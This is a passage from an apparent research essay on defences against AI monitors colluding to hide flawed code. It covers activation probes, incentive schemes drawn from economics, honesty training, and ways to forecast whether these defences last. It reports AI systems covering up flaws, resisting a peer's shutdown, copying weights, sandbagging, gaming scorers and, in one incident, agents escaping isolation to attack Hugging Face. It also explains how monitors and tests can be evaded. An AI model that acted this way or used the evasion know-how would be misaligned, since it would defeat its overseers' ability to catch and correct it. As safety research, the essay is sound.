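The best results are impressive, but no single method was always the best, and a developer would have to choose one before knowing how the monitor colludes. The code review results come from at most six collusive and six honest runs per model. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama caught just 38% of the collusion in the six other kinds of work.

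Rose and colleagues found that detection in unfamiliar settings tended to be better in models with more parameters. If that trend continued, this defence would work better as models grew. But the study covered only four models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from other differences, and the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, is also the oldest. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how well probes would work on a more capable monitor.

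The researchers also tried the Qwen probes on collusion that nobody had asked for. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a bug cut their messages short, so neither could check the work properly. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Reading what the agents wrote would have helped even less, since another model found reasoning about collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that some of these agents may have judged poorly rather than colluded, in which case there was no collusion to detect.

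### What the probes had learned

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested this kind of probe more strictly, mostly with Qwen3-14B. It reused the 50 committee scenarios and added a review board that decides whether to accept a code change. The paper identifies three problems with how researchers had evaluated such probes.

The first is that the outcome can reveal whether agents colluded. Earlier tests scored the agents after they had voted, when successful colluders had all voted for the worse option and honest agents rarely had. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.99 without using any internal activity. Before the vote, the same rule detected nothing. A probe for monitors could have a similar problem if colluding monitors in the training examples approved flawed code and honest ones reported it. The probe might learn only to recognise approvals, which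 the developer can already see.

The second problem is that in the earlier tests, every colluder had received secret instructions and no honest agent had, so a probe could have been detecting the instructions rather than the collusion. The researchers added a control group of agents that received the same collusive brief and private invitation, along with a note that they had decided not to take part. These agents then refused in the private channel. A probe that detects collusion should give them low scores.

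A probe trained by the earlier method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt another published type of detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. They then trained a new probe with refusers included among its honest examples. As reported earlier, this probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when it did not have access to the instructions. The AUROC fell less in three repetitions, to 0.75 on code review and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models.

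Removing the brief gives the probe an input unlike those it was trained on, which might explain part of the drop. But the new probe also flagged 59% of the groups whose members received the colluders' brief but did not act on it. This supports the view that the probe was detecting the assignment more than the decision to carry it out.

The third problem is that outperforming a reader of the conversation does not show that a probe has detected a decision to collude. Rose and colleagues had presented probes as a way to find collusion that such a reader would miss. In 57% of the attempts in the critique, no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote, so a reader had little to find. Even a classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts when it could wrongly flag 1% of the other groups. A probe can easily do better if it has access to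 the secret brief.

With the same limit on false alarms and scoring before the vote, the probe designed by Rose and colleagues caught 7% of attempts. The new probe, whose training included agents that refused, caught 86%, but mainly because of the brief. To measure how much of the decision itself a probe can detect, the researchers gave agents identical instructions that left them free to join or refuse. A probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused caught 45% of attempts. Training it on more agents that had joined did not improve it.

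A detection rate of 45% could still be useful. Suppose a monitor covers up a flaw in 1 of every 1,000 reviews. In 100,000 reviews, the probe would catch 45 of the 100 cover-ups and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, but a human expert would have about 1,000 reviews to recheck instead of 100,000. If the probe's misses were independent, it would miss all of five cover-ups only about 5% of the time. But if it consistently missed one kind of cover-up, a monitor that used only that kind would never trigger a correct alarm.

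### A goal in the weights

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* also includes a test without a secret brief, in which the willingness to collude came from training, as it probably would in a real monitor. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on colluding agents' replies, with the brief removed, and another on honest agents' replies. They then gave both copies the same honest instructions in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents trained on the colluding replies voted for the worse option 96% of the time, while those trained on the honest replies never did.

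The two probes, trained only on agents with written instructions, separated these groups with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.93. They still worked well on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the worse option. This is the best evidence so far that a probe could detect a colluding monitor that nobody had told to collude.

The thresholds were less reliable than the rankings. With thresholds set on the earlier examples, the probe trained with refusers flagged every group with the collusive goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest training. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive groups. A developer would have to adjust either threshold for the new model, and might need examples of that model colluding to do it well.

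The fine-tuned model had also learned from replies from agents with secret instructions, so the probes may have detected traces of how those agents wrote rather than a collusive goal. A monitor that developed such a goal during ordinary training might lack those traces.

### Will probes last longer than planted tests?

A model has much less control over its internal activity than over its words. It can leave a thought out of its written reasoning, but if it needs that thought to reach its verdict, some part of its internal activity has to represent it. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, more of it will happen in the internal activity that researchers can examine with probes.

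There is some direct evidence that probes detect something colluders use. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, researchers erased the direction the probe had found from the colluders' internal activity as they wrote, and collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction did not reduce the success rate. A model that learned to suppress this part of its activity might therefore become worse at colluding.

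Developers also have an advantage because they hold the monitor's weights. They can record its activity at every layer, repeat a review with one part of the input removed, and apply a new probe to old reviews. If they keep the probe's scores out of training, the monitor gets no feedback on what the probe detects. A planted test, by contrast, appears in full in the monitor's input.

Telling agents that they were in an evaluation weakened most of the probes, but they still detected collusion. In Rose and colleagues' tests, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for four of the five methods and rose for the other. The critique found a larger drop in the share of collusion caught at a fixed threshold, but resetting the threshold recovered much of that loss.

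The first argument against probes is that developers have to train them on collusion that they requested or built in. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested its probe on agents that had colluded without instructions, and the probe did no better than guessing. But a simple word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on the same agents, because they discussed their collusion openly.

A probe is also fitted to one model's weights, and each new model represents things somewhat differently. In probes for evaluation awareness, the layer with the strongest signal differed between model families, and further training changed the signal's strength. Even with the same model, a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 1% on committees gave 2.5% on code review. A developer can correct the false alarm rate using honest reviews, but needs examples of collusion to check how many cover-ups the probe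 now misses.

Training can also produce models that evade probes, according to other research that the critique cites. The risk is greatest if developers reward a monitor for low scores on a probe.

Probes are more likely than planted tests to keep working if a monitor only becomes more capable, because recognising a test does not by itself change the activity that produces a false approval. They are less likely to keep working if training changes in ways the developer's examples do not cover. The evidence that probes detect real collusion is currently weaker than the evidence that planted tests can catch a monitor that fails to recognise them.

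A developer might avoid part of the problem by training a probe to detect when a monitor recognises a flaw, rather than when it colludes. Examples would be easy to collect because honest monitors routinely recognise planted flaws. The developer would then flag any case where the probe detected recognition but the monitor approved the code. Neither of the two probe studies tried this.

Such a probe would need a control like the agents that refused to follow the secret brief. The brief still left a trace in those agents, and flawed code might likewise leave a trace in the activity of a monitor that does not realise anything is wrong. The training examples should therefore include flaws that honest monitors read and missed. If the probe gave missed flaws the same score as reported ones, it would be detecting bad code and could not tell a colluding monitor from a careless one.

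## Incentives and training for honest reporting

Planted tests, rewriting and probes can catch or obstruct a monitor that is disposed to collude. Incentives and honesty training are meant to remove that disposition, so they will not necessarily fail as monitors become more capable.

Economists have studied a similar problem among people, in which an employer hires a supervisor who understands the work better than the employer does and may leave things out of the report. The remedies economists propose don't require the employer to become as expert as the supervisor.

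### A supervisor who can take a bribe

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) described a three-level organisation, and he published a formal version of the model in 1986. An agent does the work, a supervisor learns something about how well the agent did it, and a principal relies on the supervisor's report. In monitor collusion, the policy is the agent, the monitor is the supervisor and the developer is the principal.

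In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts and a supervisor inspects a sample for faults. If the principal can see every payment between the two, a fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, a fixed salary is not enough, because the supervisor is then rewarded for staying silent but not for telling the truth. Tirole expected most of these hidden rewards to be favours rather than money.

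To prevent collusion, the principal has to outbid the agent:

reward for a true report ≥ the most the agent can offer for silence

Suppose a report would cost the worker 100. The worker would pay up to 100 to prevent it, so the principal has to offer the supervisor at least 100 for a true report. If what the worker can offer in return for silence is worth only half as much to the supervisor as it costs the worker, a reward of 50 is enough. The principal pays only when there is something to report, so if that happens in one job out of ten, a reward of 100 costs an average of 10 per job.

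Punishing the agent more severely can make collusion harder to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that a heavier punishment raises the bribe the agent is willing to pay. If the agent would lose 150 instead of 100, the principal has to raise the monitor's reward for honest reporting to 150 as well. Similarly, a developer who threatens to delete the policy for sabotage could give a sympathetic monitor more reason to stay silent.

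A supervisor can also agree not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. It finds that the principal can ignore this possibility if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. A monitor that deliberately avoids looking doesn't meet the strict definition of monitor collusion, because it never recognises the flaw, but the flaw still goes unreported. Unlike a penalty for lying, a reward for each flaw found also discourages this avoidance.

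### Second auditors and secret rewards

A principal can reduce the necessary reward by sometimes sending a second auditor. Kofman and Lawarrée compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but do not collude. Suppose an external auditor rechecks 20% of the jobs that the supervisor approves and always finds the fault. A bribe then gives the worker only an 80% chance of escape, so the worker will pay at most 80. If the supervisor loses 50 when the external auditor exposes a cover-up, taking the bribe also carries an expected loss of 10, so a reward of 70 is enough to prevent collusion.

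A monitor's external auditor might be a human expert or an unrelated model. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that their external auditor is honest, but a developer would have to establish that theirs is.

The principal may not know whether the supervisor is honest either. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models this case. Deterrence becomes expensive because the principal has to reward honest supervisors as well as dishonest ones for refusing bribes. If 90% of supervisors would have told the truth anyway, paying 100 per report means paying 1,000 for each report that the reward changes. Allowing some collusion can then be cheaper. That may be sensible for a firm that loses a little money to each dishonest supervisor, but not for a developer who fears that a single flaw could be disastrous.

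*Making Corruption Harder* (Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang, 2018) studied another way to save money, which is to randomise the supervisor's reward and keep it secret from the agent. In the example above, suppose the worker makes a single offer that the supervisor can only accept or refuse. If both know that the reward for a report is 50, the worker offers slightly more than 50 and the bribe always succeeds. Now suppose the principal picks the reward at random between 0 and 100 and tells only the supervisor. The worker's best offer is now 50, which fails half the time. The worker's expected gain from bribery drops from about 50 to 25, although the average reward for a report is still 50.

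Ortner and Chassang found that random rewards do not always help. Whether they do depends on what private information the agent and the supervisor already have, which the principal usually cannot observe. If both are copies of one model, they may have little information that is hidden from each other.

### What changed when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for the plants

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides some of the best evidence that changing incentives can make inspectors more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The law required each plant to hire and pay an auditor to measure its pollution. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

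The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers visited without warning to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

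Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings for particulates, a type of air pollution, fell just within the legal limit, at 75–100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings just within the limit | Engineers' readings just within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, while the engineers found 59% over it. Across all the pollutants measured, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

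Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at the others. The difference persisted when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself. The firms had the same skills under both systems, so the improvement came from their greater willingness to report what they found.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, a rise that could have been due to chance. A policy that predicts honest reports might similarly plant fewer flaws, but only if the consequences of a report affect its behaviour.

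The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the treated plants received every part at once. Reported pollution jumped at those plants when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But Duflo and colleagues expected some parts not to work alone. For example, a higher fee would do little if the plant could still choose its auditor.

### What carries over to AI monitors

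Some of the Gujarat reforms have direct equivalents for AI monitors. A software team with a deadline may prefer a lenient monitor, just as a plant prefers a lenient auditor, so the team should not choose the monitor or set its alarm threshold. Idowu and colleagues, who map human anti-collusion measures to AI agents, likewise recommend that the people who train agents for performance not control collusion detection. A developer can also assign monitors at random and have experts repeat some of the monitors' reviews.

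Random assignment and rotation help only if the monitors differ. Tirole argued that long relationships make it easier for supervisors and agents to collude, which is one reason organisations rotate staff. Replacing a monitor with another copy of the same model removes any memory it had built up with the model it monitors, but the new copy has the same weights.

The engineers in Gujarat could also measure the same pollution as the auditors, with the same equipment. But a developer who repeats a monitor's review may be unable to find the flaw that the monitor covered up. The bonuses would then reward the monitor for agreeing with the developer, even when both approve bad code.

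The reward is harder to carry over to AI monitors. An auditor can spend 52,500 rupees, but it is unclear what a developer could offer a monitor. Developers often speak of rewarding a model during training, but this reward is a number that determines how training adjusts the model's weights, and the model need not want the number to be high. Once training ends, there may be no reward at all.

Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study that added a penalty to the learning rule of simple pricing programs. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. That is encouraging, but the penalty worked by changing what the programs learned to do. A developer who penalises a language model in this way is training it, so the result depends on what the model learns rather than on whether an offer was generous.

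A developer could offer a monitor something in return for evidence of collusion, such as a promise to pursue one of the monitor's aims. This would work only if the monitor had an aim the developer was willing to serve and believed the developer would keep the promise. A more capable monitor might be better at judging whether the promise was genuine, which could make an honest developer's offers more effective. It could also discover that the developer had made the same promise in tests and never kept it.

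Threats have similar problems. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy, modify or reset AI agents with almost no effort, so a penalty attached to one version may not deter the next. They also note that some agents may collude without internally representing that they are doing so, and therefore cannot confess. This second problem does not apply to monitor collusion in the strict sense.

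### When copies pool their gains

In Tirole's model, the supervisor and the agent have separate interests, but two copies of an AI model with the same hidden aim may not. If the monitor values the policy's success as much as its own, silence in the earlier example is worth 100 to it even without a bribe, so there is no payment to detect or bargain to disrupt. The secret random reward, which blocked half the bribes between people, would then prevent almost no collusion, because the monitor stays silent whenever the reward is less than 100.

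Offering leniency to the first to confess is also much less effective against copies of a model that care only about a shared aim. Leniency works on companies in a cartel because each fears that another will confess first. In the European truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel, while the other members had to pay. Copies with a shared aim would gain from betraying each other only if immunity served that aim better than collusion did.

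Rewards for reporting can even give such a pair a reason to produce flaws. Suppose that, before any reward, the pair gains 60 from a hidden flaw and loses 40 from a reported one. Reporting a flaw is then at least as good for them as hiding it only if the reward is at least 100. But with a reward of 100, they gain 100 − 40 = 60 each time the policy plants a flaw and the monitor reports it, which is better for them than planting nothing. Idowu and colleagues warn of a similar scheme, in which agents take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

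No reward for the policy's flaws can solve both problems. The reward has to be at least 100 to make the pair report a flaw and at most 40 to make planting and reporting one unprofitable. The developer also needs some other way to catch hidden flaws. If independent checks catch a share q of them, with the same loss of 40, the expected value of a hidden flaw is

60(1 − q) − 40q = 60 − 100q

The pair's expected payoff from hiding a flaw is negative once the checks catch more than 60% of hidden flaws. If the reward is also below 40, the pair does best by planting no flaws. If the pair lost 540 instead of 40 when a flaw was discovered, the checks would have to catch only 10%. But the larger loss has to matter to the models, which again requires finding something they value.

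### Paying only for reports the developer can verify

In Tirole's 1986 model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. An AI monitor may be able to do both, so a developer who rewards every alarm will receive false ones. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving a bounty only after an overseer has verified the report, but checking ambiguous reports could overwhelm the system.

A developer can avoid most of the work of verifying reports by planting flaws, whose locations it already knows, and rewarding the monitor only for reporting those. The policy then cannot earn rewards by creating more flaws. The monitor still has a reason to report the policy's flaws if it can't tell them from the planted ones.

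Suppose there are 100 planted flaws for every real one, and that covering up a real flaw is worth 100 points to the monitor. For each real flaw, a monitor that covers up everything gains 100 points, while one that reports everything collects 100 rewards for planted flaws. Reporting is therefore the better choice if each reward is worth more than 1 point. If only half the flaws are planted, the reward has to exceed 100 points.

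This scheme has the same weakness as any other use of planted flaws. A monitor that is good enough at recognising tests can report the planted flaws, collect the rewards and still cover for the policy. The rewards are meant to make the monitor willing to report honestly, but the easiest way to verify its reports works only if the monitor can't tell planted flaws from real ones.

### Collusion among many different systems

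The reward needed to prevent collusion falls as the number of potential informers grows. In the earlier example, a worker who loses 100 if anyone reports a fault can bribe a single supervisor whose reward for reporting is 30. With four supervisors, each of whom could report the fault and collect 30, the worker would have to pay at least 120 in bribes, which is more than the loss they would prevent. If the principal pays only the first supervisor to report, a reward slightly above 25 is enough to prevent collusion.

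This supports Drexler's argument that collusion among AI systems becomes harder to sustain as the systems become more varied. Each additional party might tell the developer. Greater ability doesn't necessarily remove this obstacle, because a very capable model may be excellent at hiding a flaw but still unable to give another model a reason to stay silent.

Idowu and colleagues also cite some experimental support, a 2025 study in which language model agents colluded less over prices when there were more of them and when their algorithms were more diverse. They recommend mixing models from different developers and regularly introducing new ones. But colluding over prices earns each agent its own profit, so the study doesn't show how monitors with a shared aim would behave.

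The main objection to Drexler's argument is that models from different developers may still have similar motives. If all four supervisors would protect the worker anyway, the worker does not have to bribe any of them. The argument also assumes that the developer will investigate a single honest report even when the other three supervisors approve the work, although doing so produces more false alarms.

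### Models that protect other models

The peer preservation experiments described earlier are the best available evidence about whether models from different developers have similar motives.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six developers, and all eight protected a peer from shutdown without being asked, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to one company's training. Besides the errors and disabled shutdown processes already mentioned, some models pretended to comply or tried to copy the peer's weights elsewhere.

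The models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative peers more often. The 99% rate mentioned earlier is a maximum across models and conditions, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical model would protect a peer. Models also tried harder to preserve themselves when a peer was present.

In Tirole's terms, these models behaved as though someone had already bribed them. Tirole cites a human example from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French organisations usually sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about them. If a monitor places a value of 30 on protecting the policy, the developer has to add 30 to the reward that would otherwise be enough for honest reporting.

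The scenarios were artificial, which may have inflated the rates. They introduced the peer, its history with the model and the coming shutdown all at once, which made the peer's fate unusually prominent. A model trained on many stories about loyal machines might simply continue the story that the scenario resembles. A monitor reviewing a code change would normally see none of this background.

The artificial setting could also have lowered the rates at which models protected their peers, if they suspected a test and behaved better as a result. The effect of cooperation is harder to attribute to artificiality, because the models' behaviour changed when the researchers changed the peer's past conduct. But a consistent response to an invented scenario is still only weak evidence of what a model would do in ordinary work.

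In the replication, models protected a human employee about as much as an AI peer, which suggests that the motive may be a general reluctance to cause harm. A developer can partly avoid triggering this reluctance by not telling the monitor what will happen to the policy. The monitor may still guess that developers retrain or withdraw models that plant flaws. If so, knowing more about how developers work could make a sympathetic monitor more protective, even if it is no more hostile to the developer.

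### Does honesty training generalise?

If a developer cannot find a reward that the monitor values, it can try to change the monitor's values through training. Training covers only the situations the developer thinks to include, so its usefulness depends on how well it generalises to others. Rivera and colleagues retrained monitors on one kind of collusion, but under most methods the monitors still approved other kinds of misbehaviour 14–20% of the time.

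Some of the remaining approvals may be honest mistakes. The same models had failed to spot the problem, or had misjudged it, in 18–25% of these items before the researchers trained them to collude. The retrained monitors therefore did about as well as models that had never learned to collude. More honesty training will not help with flaws that the monitor can't detect.

After training with any of three methods, monitors reported 98–99% of the kind of collusion used in training. But one method removed 83% of the collusion of other kinds, while another removed only 58%. A developer who has found only one kind of collusion can't measure this difference, and so can't tell which methods generalise well.

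The collusion may also have been easy to train away. As a comparison, Rivera and colleagues trained some monitors on 300 ordinary conversations instead of honest reviews. This reduced collusion by the Llama monitors from 91% to 56%, but had no such effect on the Qwen monitors. If unrelated training can remove much of a model's willingness to collude, that willingness was probably fragile.

Whether honest reporting generalises beyond the training cases depends on what the monitor learns from the honest reviews. It might learn to report all misbehaviour, only this particular kind, or whatever resembles the training examples. All three rules produce the same answers during training. Varied examples help to separate them, because a narrow rule has to become more complicated to fit each new kind of case, while a rule to report all misbehaviour already fits.

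Greater capability could help or do harm here. A better model may understand the general principle behind 300 examples and apply it to cases the developer never considered, but it may also be better at learning an exact rule about when the developer expects honesty. The experiments used two models of about the same size, so they do not show which effect is larger.

Honesty training has a practical advantage over replacing the monitor with a weaker model, because the retrained monitors kept their general ability, apart from a drop in mathematical accuracy in one case. Retraining also makes the monitor slightly different from the policy, so the monitor will not necessarily cover up everything the policy would, at least until the developer trains the next policy from the corrected monitor or gives both the same training.

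### How a monitor can appear corrected

A monitor that infers that it may be in training may report every flaw it finds there, even if it would hide the policy's flaws in real use. Every review then earns the full reward, so reinforcement learning has no dishonest reviews to correct. Training on examples of honest reviews also changes little, because the monitor is already writing similar ones.

Training can also improve a monitor's test results without making it more honest in real use, even if the monitor didn't plan this. Suppose a monitor colludes only when nobody seems to be watching, and the developer retrains it on reviews that look like official checks. It may become more honest in official checks, where it was already fairly honest, and behave the same as before elsewhere.

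Retraining a monitor can also select for collusion that is harder to spot, because developers train on the cases they catch, which tend to be the easiest to detect. If a monitor covers up careless flaws in login pages and subtle flaws in encryption, the developer will probably find the login cases first. Retraining may then remove the collusion that would have exposed the monitor, while the monitor continues to cover up the encryption flaws.

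The result of a check depends on both the monitor's honesty and its skill at recognising checks. Suppose a developer thinks retraining had a 50% chance of working and that an honest monitor would pass the check 95% of the time. If a monitor that only appears honest would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence that retraining worked to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If a more capable but equally dishonest monitor would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that confidence to only about 51%.

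The training is equally likely to have worked in both cases, but in the second the developer can no longer tell which kind of monitor it has. Having experts recheck a random sample of real approvals could help, because this doesn't depend on how the monitor behaves when it suspects a test.

Developers can also make the problem worse by retraining a monitor until it passes. If they test ten retrained versions and keep the first to pass, they favour honest versions but also versions that are good at passing. In the example with the more capable monitor, the two kinds pass at almost the same rate, so repeated attempts would produce a monitor that passes without making it much more likely to be honest. Developers can at least preserve whatever information some checks provide by keeping those checks out of this process and not retraining in response to them.

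## Evidence that would show whether a defence lasts

A check that a developer keeps out of retraining may show whether today's monitor is honest, but not whether it will work on the monitor's successor. That depends on how fast monitors get better at defeating the check, and how fast the developer can strengthen it at an acceptable cost.

Suppose each new generation of models multiplies the work a defence requires by a, and better tools divide it by b. After n generations, the work has changed by a factor of

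(a / b)ⁿ

The defence lasts if a is no larger than b, or if the ability levels off before the work becomes impractical. Most studies test a defence against only one generation of models, so they measure neither a nor b.

### Planted tests over five generations

A monitor's ability to tell planted cases from real ones can be measured as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the monitor is to cover up a real flaw than a planted one. If, hypothetically, this ratio doubled each generation, it would be 2⁵ = 32 times as high after five generations. The developer would then need 32 times as many planted cases per real one to keep the same odds of catching the monitor.

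Whether that is practical depends on how many flaws the developer plants to begin with. If sabotage occurs in 1 of 1,600 tasks, planting 100 flaws for every real case adds about 6% to the normal workload. Planting 32 times as many adds 200%, or two planted cases for every ordinary task. A developer might accept that for its most sensitive systems, but probably not for all its code.

The forecast is sensitive to the growth rate. If more realistic cases limit growth to a factor of 1.5 per generation, the developer needs only 7.6 times as many cases after five generations, which adds 47% to the workload. If the ratio triples each generation, the developer needs 243 times as many, or about 15 planted cases for every ordinary change. Overestimating the growth factor by a third, as 2 instead of 1.5, makes the forecast about four times too high, while the same percentage error in the starting ratio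 makes it only a third too high.

Doubling is plausible. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the rise in AUROC from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro corresponds to the ratio rising from about 9 to 23. But that is one pair of models, and they were judging whether other models were being tested.

### A study that could measure both rates

A useful study would cover at least four or five generations of models, with several sizes from each, to separate the effect of size from that of newer training methods. It would test two versions of each defence, one that never changes and one that a team updates for every generation within a fixed budget.

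Suppose the unchanged version catches 90%, 70%, 40% and 15% of cover-ups over four generations of models, while the updated one catches 90%, 88%, 89% and 87%. The first series shows how fast the models are getting better at evading the defence, and the second shows that the defenders are keeping up. But if each update took twice as much staff time as the one before, the defence would last only as long as the developer could supply that time.

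Keeping a test unchanged is hard. In September 2026, OpenAI slightly updated a test of whether models try to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 5% on the original version and 7.3% on the new one. A difference of that size could be mistaken for a trend, so researchers who change a test should run both versions on the same models.

The researchers should also measure each ability both by prompting the model to do its best, for example at picking out the staged case from a pair, and by training a copy on examples with the right answers and testing it on new ones. Prompting alone can miss much of what a model is able to do. GPT-5.4-mini recovered far more hidden messages once researchers gave it the correct symbols.

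Training has the opposite problem, because it may teach the model something it could not do before. Varying the number of training examples can help show whether the model already had the ability. If 50 examples are enough, it probably had most of the ability already, but if it needs 50,000, the ability may be new. Every generation of model should get the same training, because otherwise a bigger training budget could be mistaken for a more capable model. Researchers also need to test the model without this training to measure its propensity, since a copy trained to recognise tests shows only what a monitor could do.

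Before each new model arrives, people who disagree about the defences should register their predictions, with probabilities. Suppose those who expect a defence to weaken give an 80% chance that its updated version will catch fewer cover-ups than before, and those who expect it to keep up give 20%. If it does catch fewer, someone who was undecided should favour the first group by 4 to 1. If both groups had given 80%, that person would have no reason to favour either group after the same result.

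Developers could also register their own limits. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour generalises. Outsiders could check this commitment more easily if the company published the limit before testing its next model.

### Deciding results for each defence

| Defence | Quantity to measure | Result that would show it holding | Result that would show it failing |
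|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | How many times likelier the monitor is to cover up a real flaw than a planted one | The ratio stays flat, or the developer can afford enough extra cases to offset its growth | The ratio grows faster than the developer can add cases or make them more realistic |
| Rewriting | The difference in cover-up rates between marked and unmarked flaws after rewriting, and the flaws an honest monitor misses because of it | The difference stays near zero and honest monitors still find the flaws | The difference grows, or removing it takes rewriting that hides real flaws |
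| A different or weaker model | The share of deliberate flaws it catches among those that a copy of the policy approves | The share stays steady as policies and checkers both improve | The share falls with each generation |
| Reading reasoning and internal activity | The share of cover-ups detected at a fixed false alarm rate, for kinds of collusion not used to build the detector | The share stays steady on new models | The share falls even after the developer adjusts the detector |
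| Incentives | The change in honest reports when the reward rises, in cases the monitor takes to be real | Reports become more honest, including in random re-checks | The reward has no effect, or works only in cases the monitor recognises as tests |
| Honesty training | The cover-up rate for kinds of misbehaviour left out of training, and in random re-checks of real work | It falls about as far as the rate for the kinds used in training | The gap between the two widens with each generation |

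For now, researchers would have to use flaws written by a policy trained to sabotage, and monitors trained to collude, both of which have the limits already described. The incentives row is the hardest to fill in, because researchers would first have to find a reward that monitors respond to.

The study would also have to be much larger than most existing ones. If a defence's detection rate fell from 80% to 70% between two model generations, researchers would need about 290 cover-ups from each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The code review tests of activation probes had at most six collusive runs per model.

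### When a defence only seems to hold

A model may hide the ability a study is trying to measure, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the company concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The test shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but not whether it does so on its own.

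Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, would make a defence look more durable than it is. A model can fake a low score much more easily than a high one, so evidence that a monitor can spot tests is more trustworthy than evidence that it can't. Training the monitor on the right answers should make this ability harder to hide. If the gap between its scores with prompting alone and its scores after training widened with each generation of models, that could be a sign of sandbagging, although more capable models may also just learn more from the same examples.

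A model that hides nothing can still do badly on a test because the researchers used the wrong prompt or too little training. OpenAI treats its own capability results as lower bounds because further training, longer runs or different supporting software might reveal more ability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a monitor has some ability, and the researchers' methods would reveal that ability 60% of the time if it were present. If they find nothing, there is still about a 29% chance that the monitor has it. If their methods would reveal it 95% of the time, that chance drops to about 5%.

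Researchers can estimate how well their methods detect hidden abilities by testing them on a known case. One team could train a model to have an ability and conceal it, and a second team could try to bring it out. If the second team usually succeeded, a failure to find the same ability in an ordinary model would be stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

Even an accurate measurement of past growth may be a poor guide to the next model. For example, control over written reasoning rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol, and a straight line through those figures gives 30.5% for the next generation. Astra reached 60.9%, about twice the forecast, while GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later the same month, reached only 23.2%. It is therefore safer to forecast one generation ahead and revise after each release than to make a single forecast five generations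 ahead.

### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident offers evidence about how agents behave together outside experiments designed to study cooperation. Two staff members of METR, which measures what AI models can do, investigated it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers 7–13 July.

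OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on problems from ExploitGym and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it, so the pressure or attraction was stronger than 700 out of 1,200 suggests. But these figures do not measure how often a typical agent would join such an attack, because the transcripts OpenAI supplied came mainly from a search for agents that had used the board, and most of the agents OpenAI started do not appear to have used it.

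Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scoring program and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, though several of these believed they had already lost their chance to pass. A developer might struggle to win over such an agent with a reward that benefits only that agent.

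One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, which could explain part of this behaviour. Investigating that explanation was outside the report's scope.

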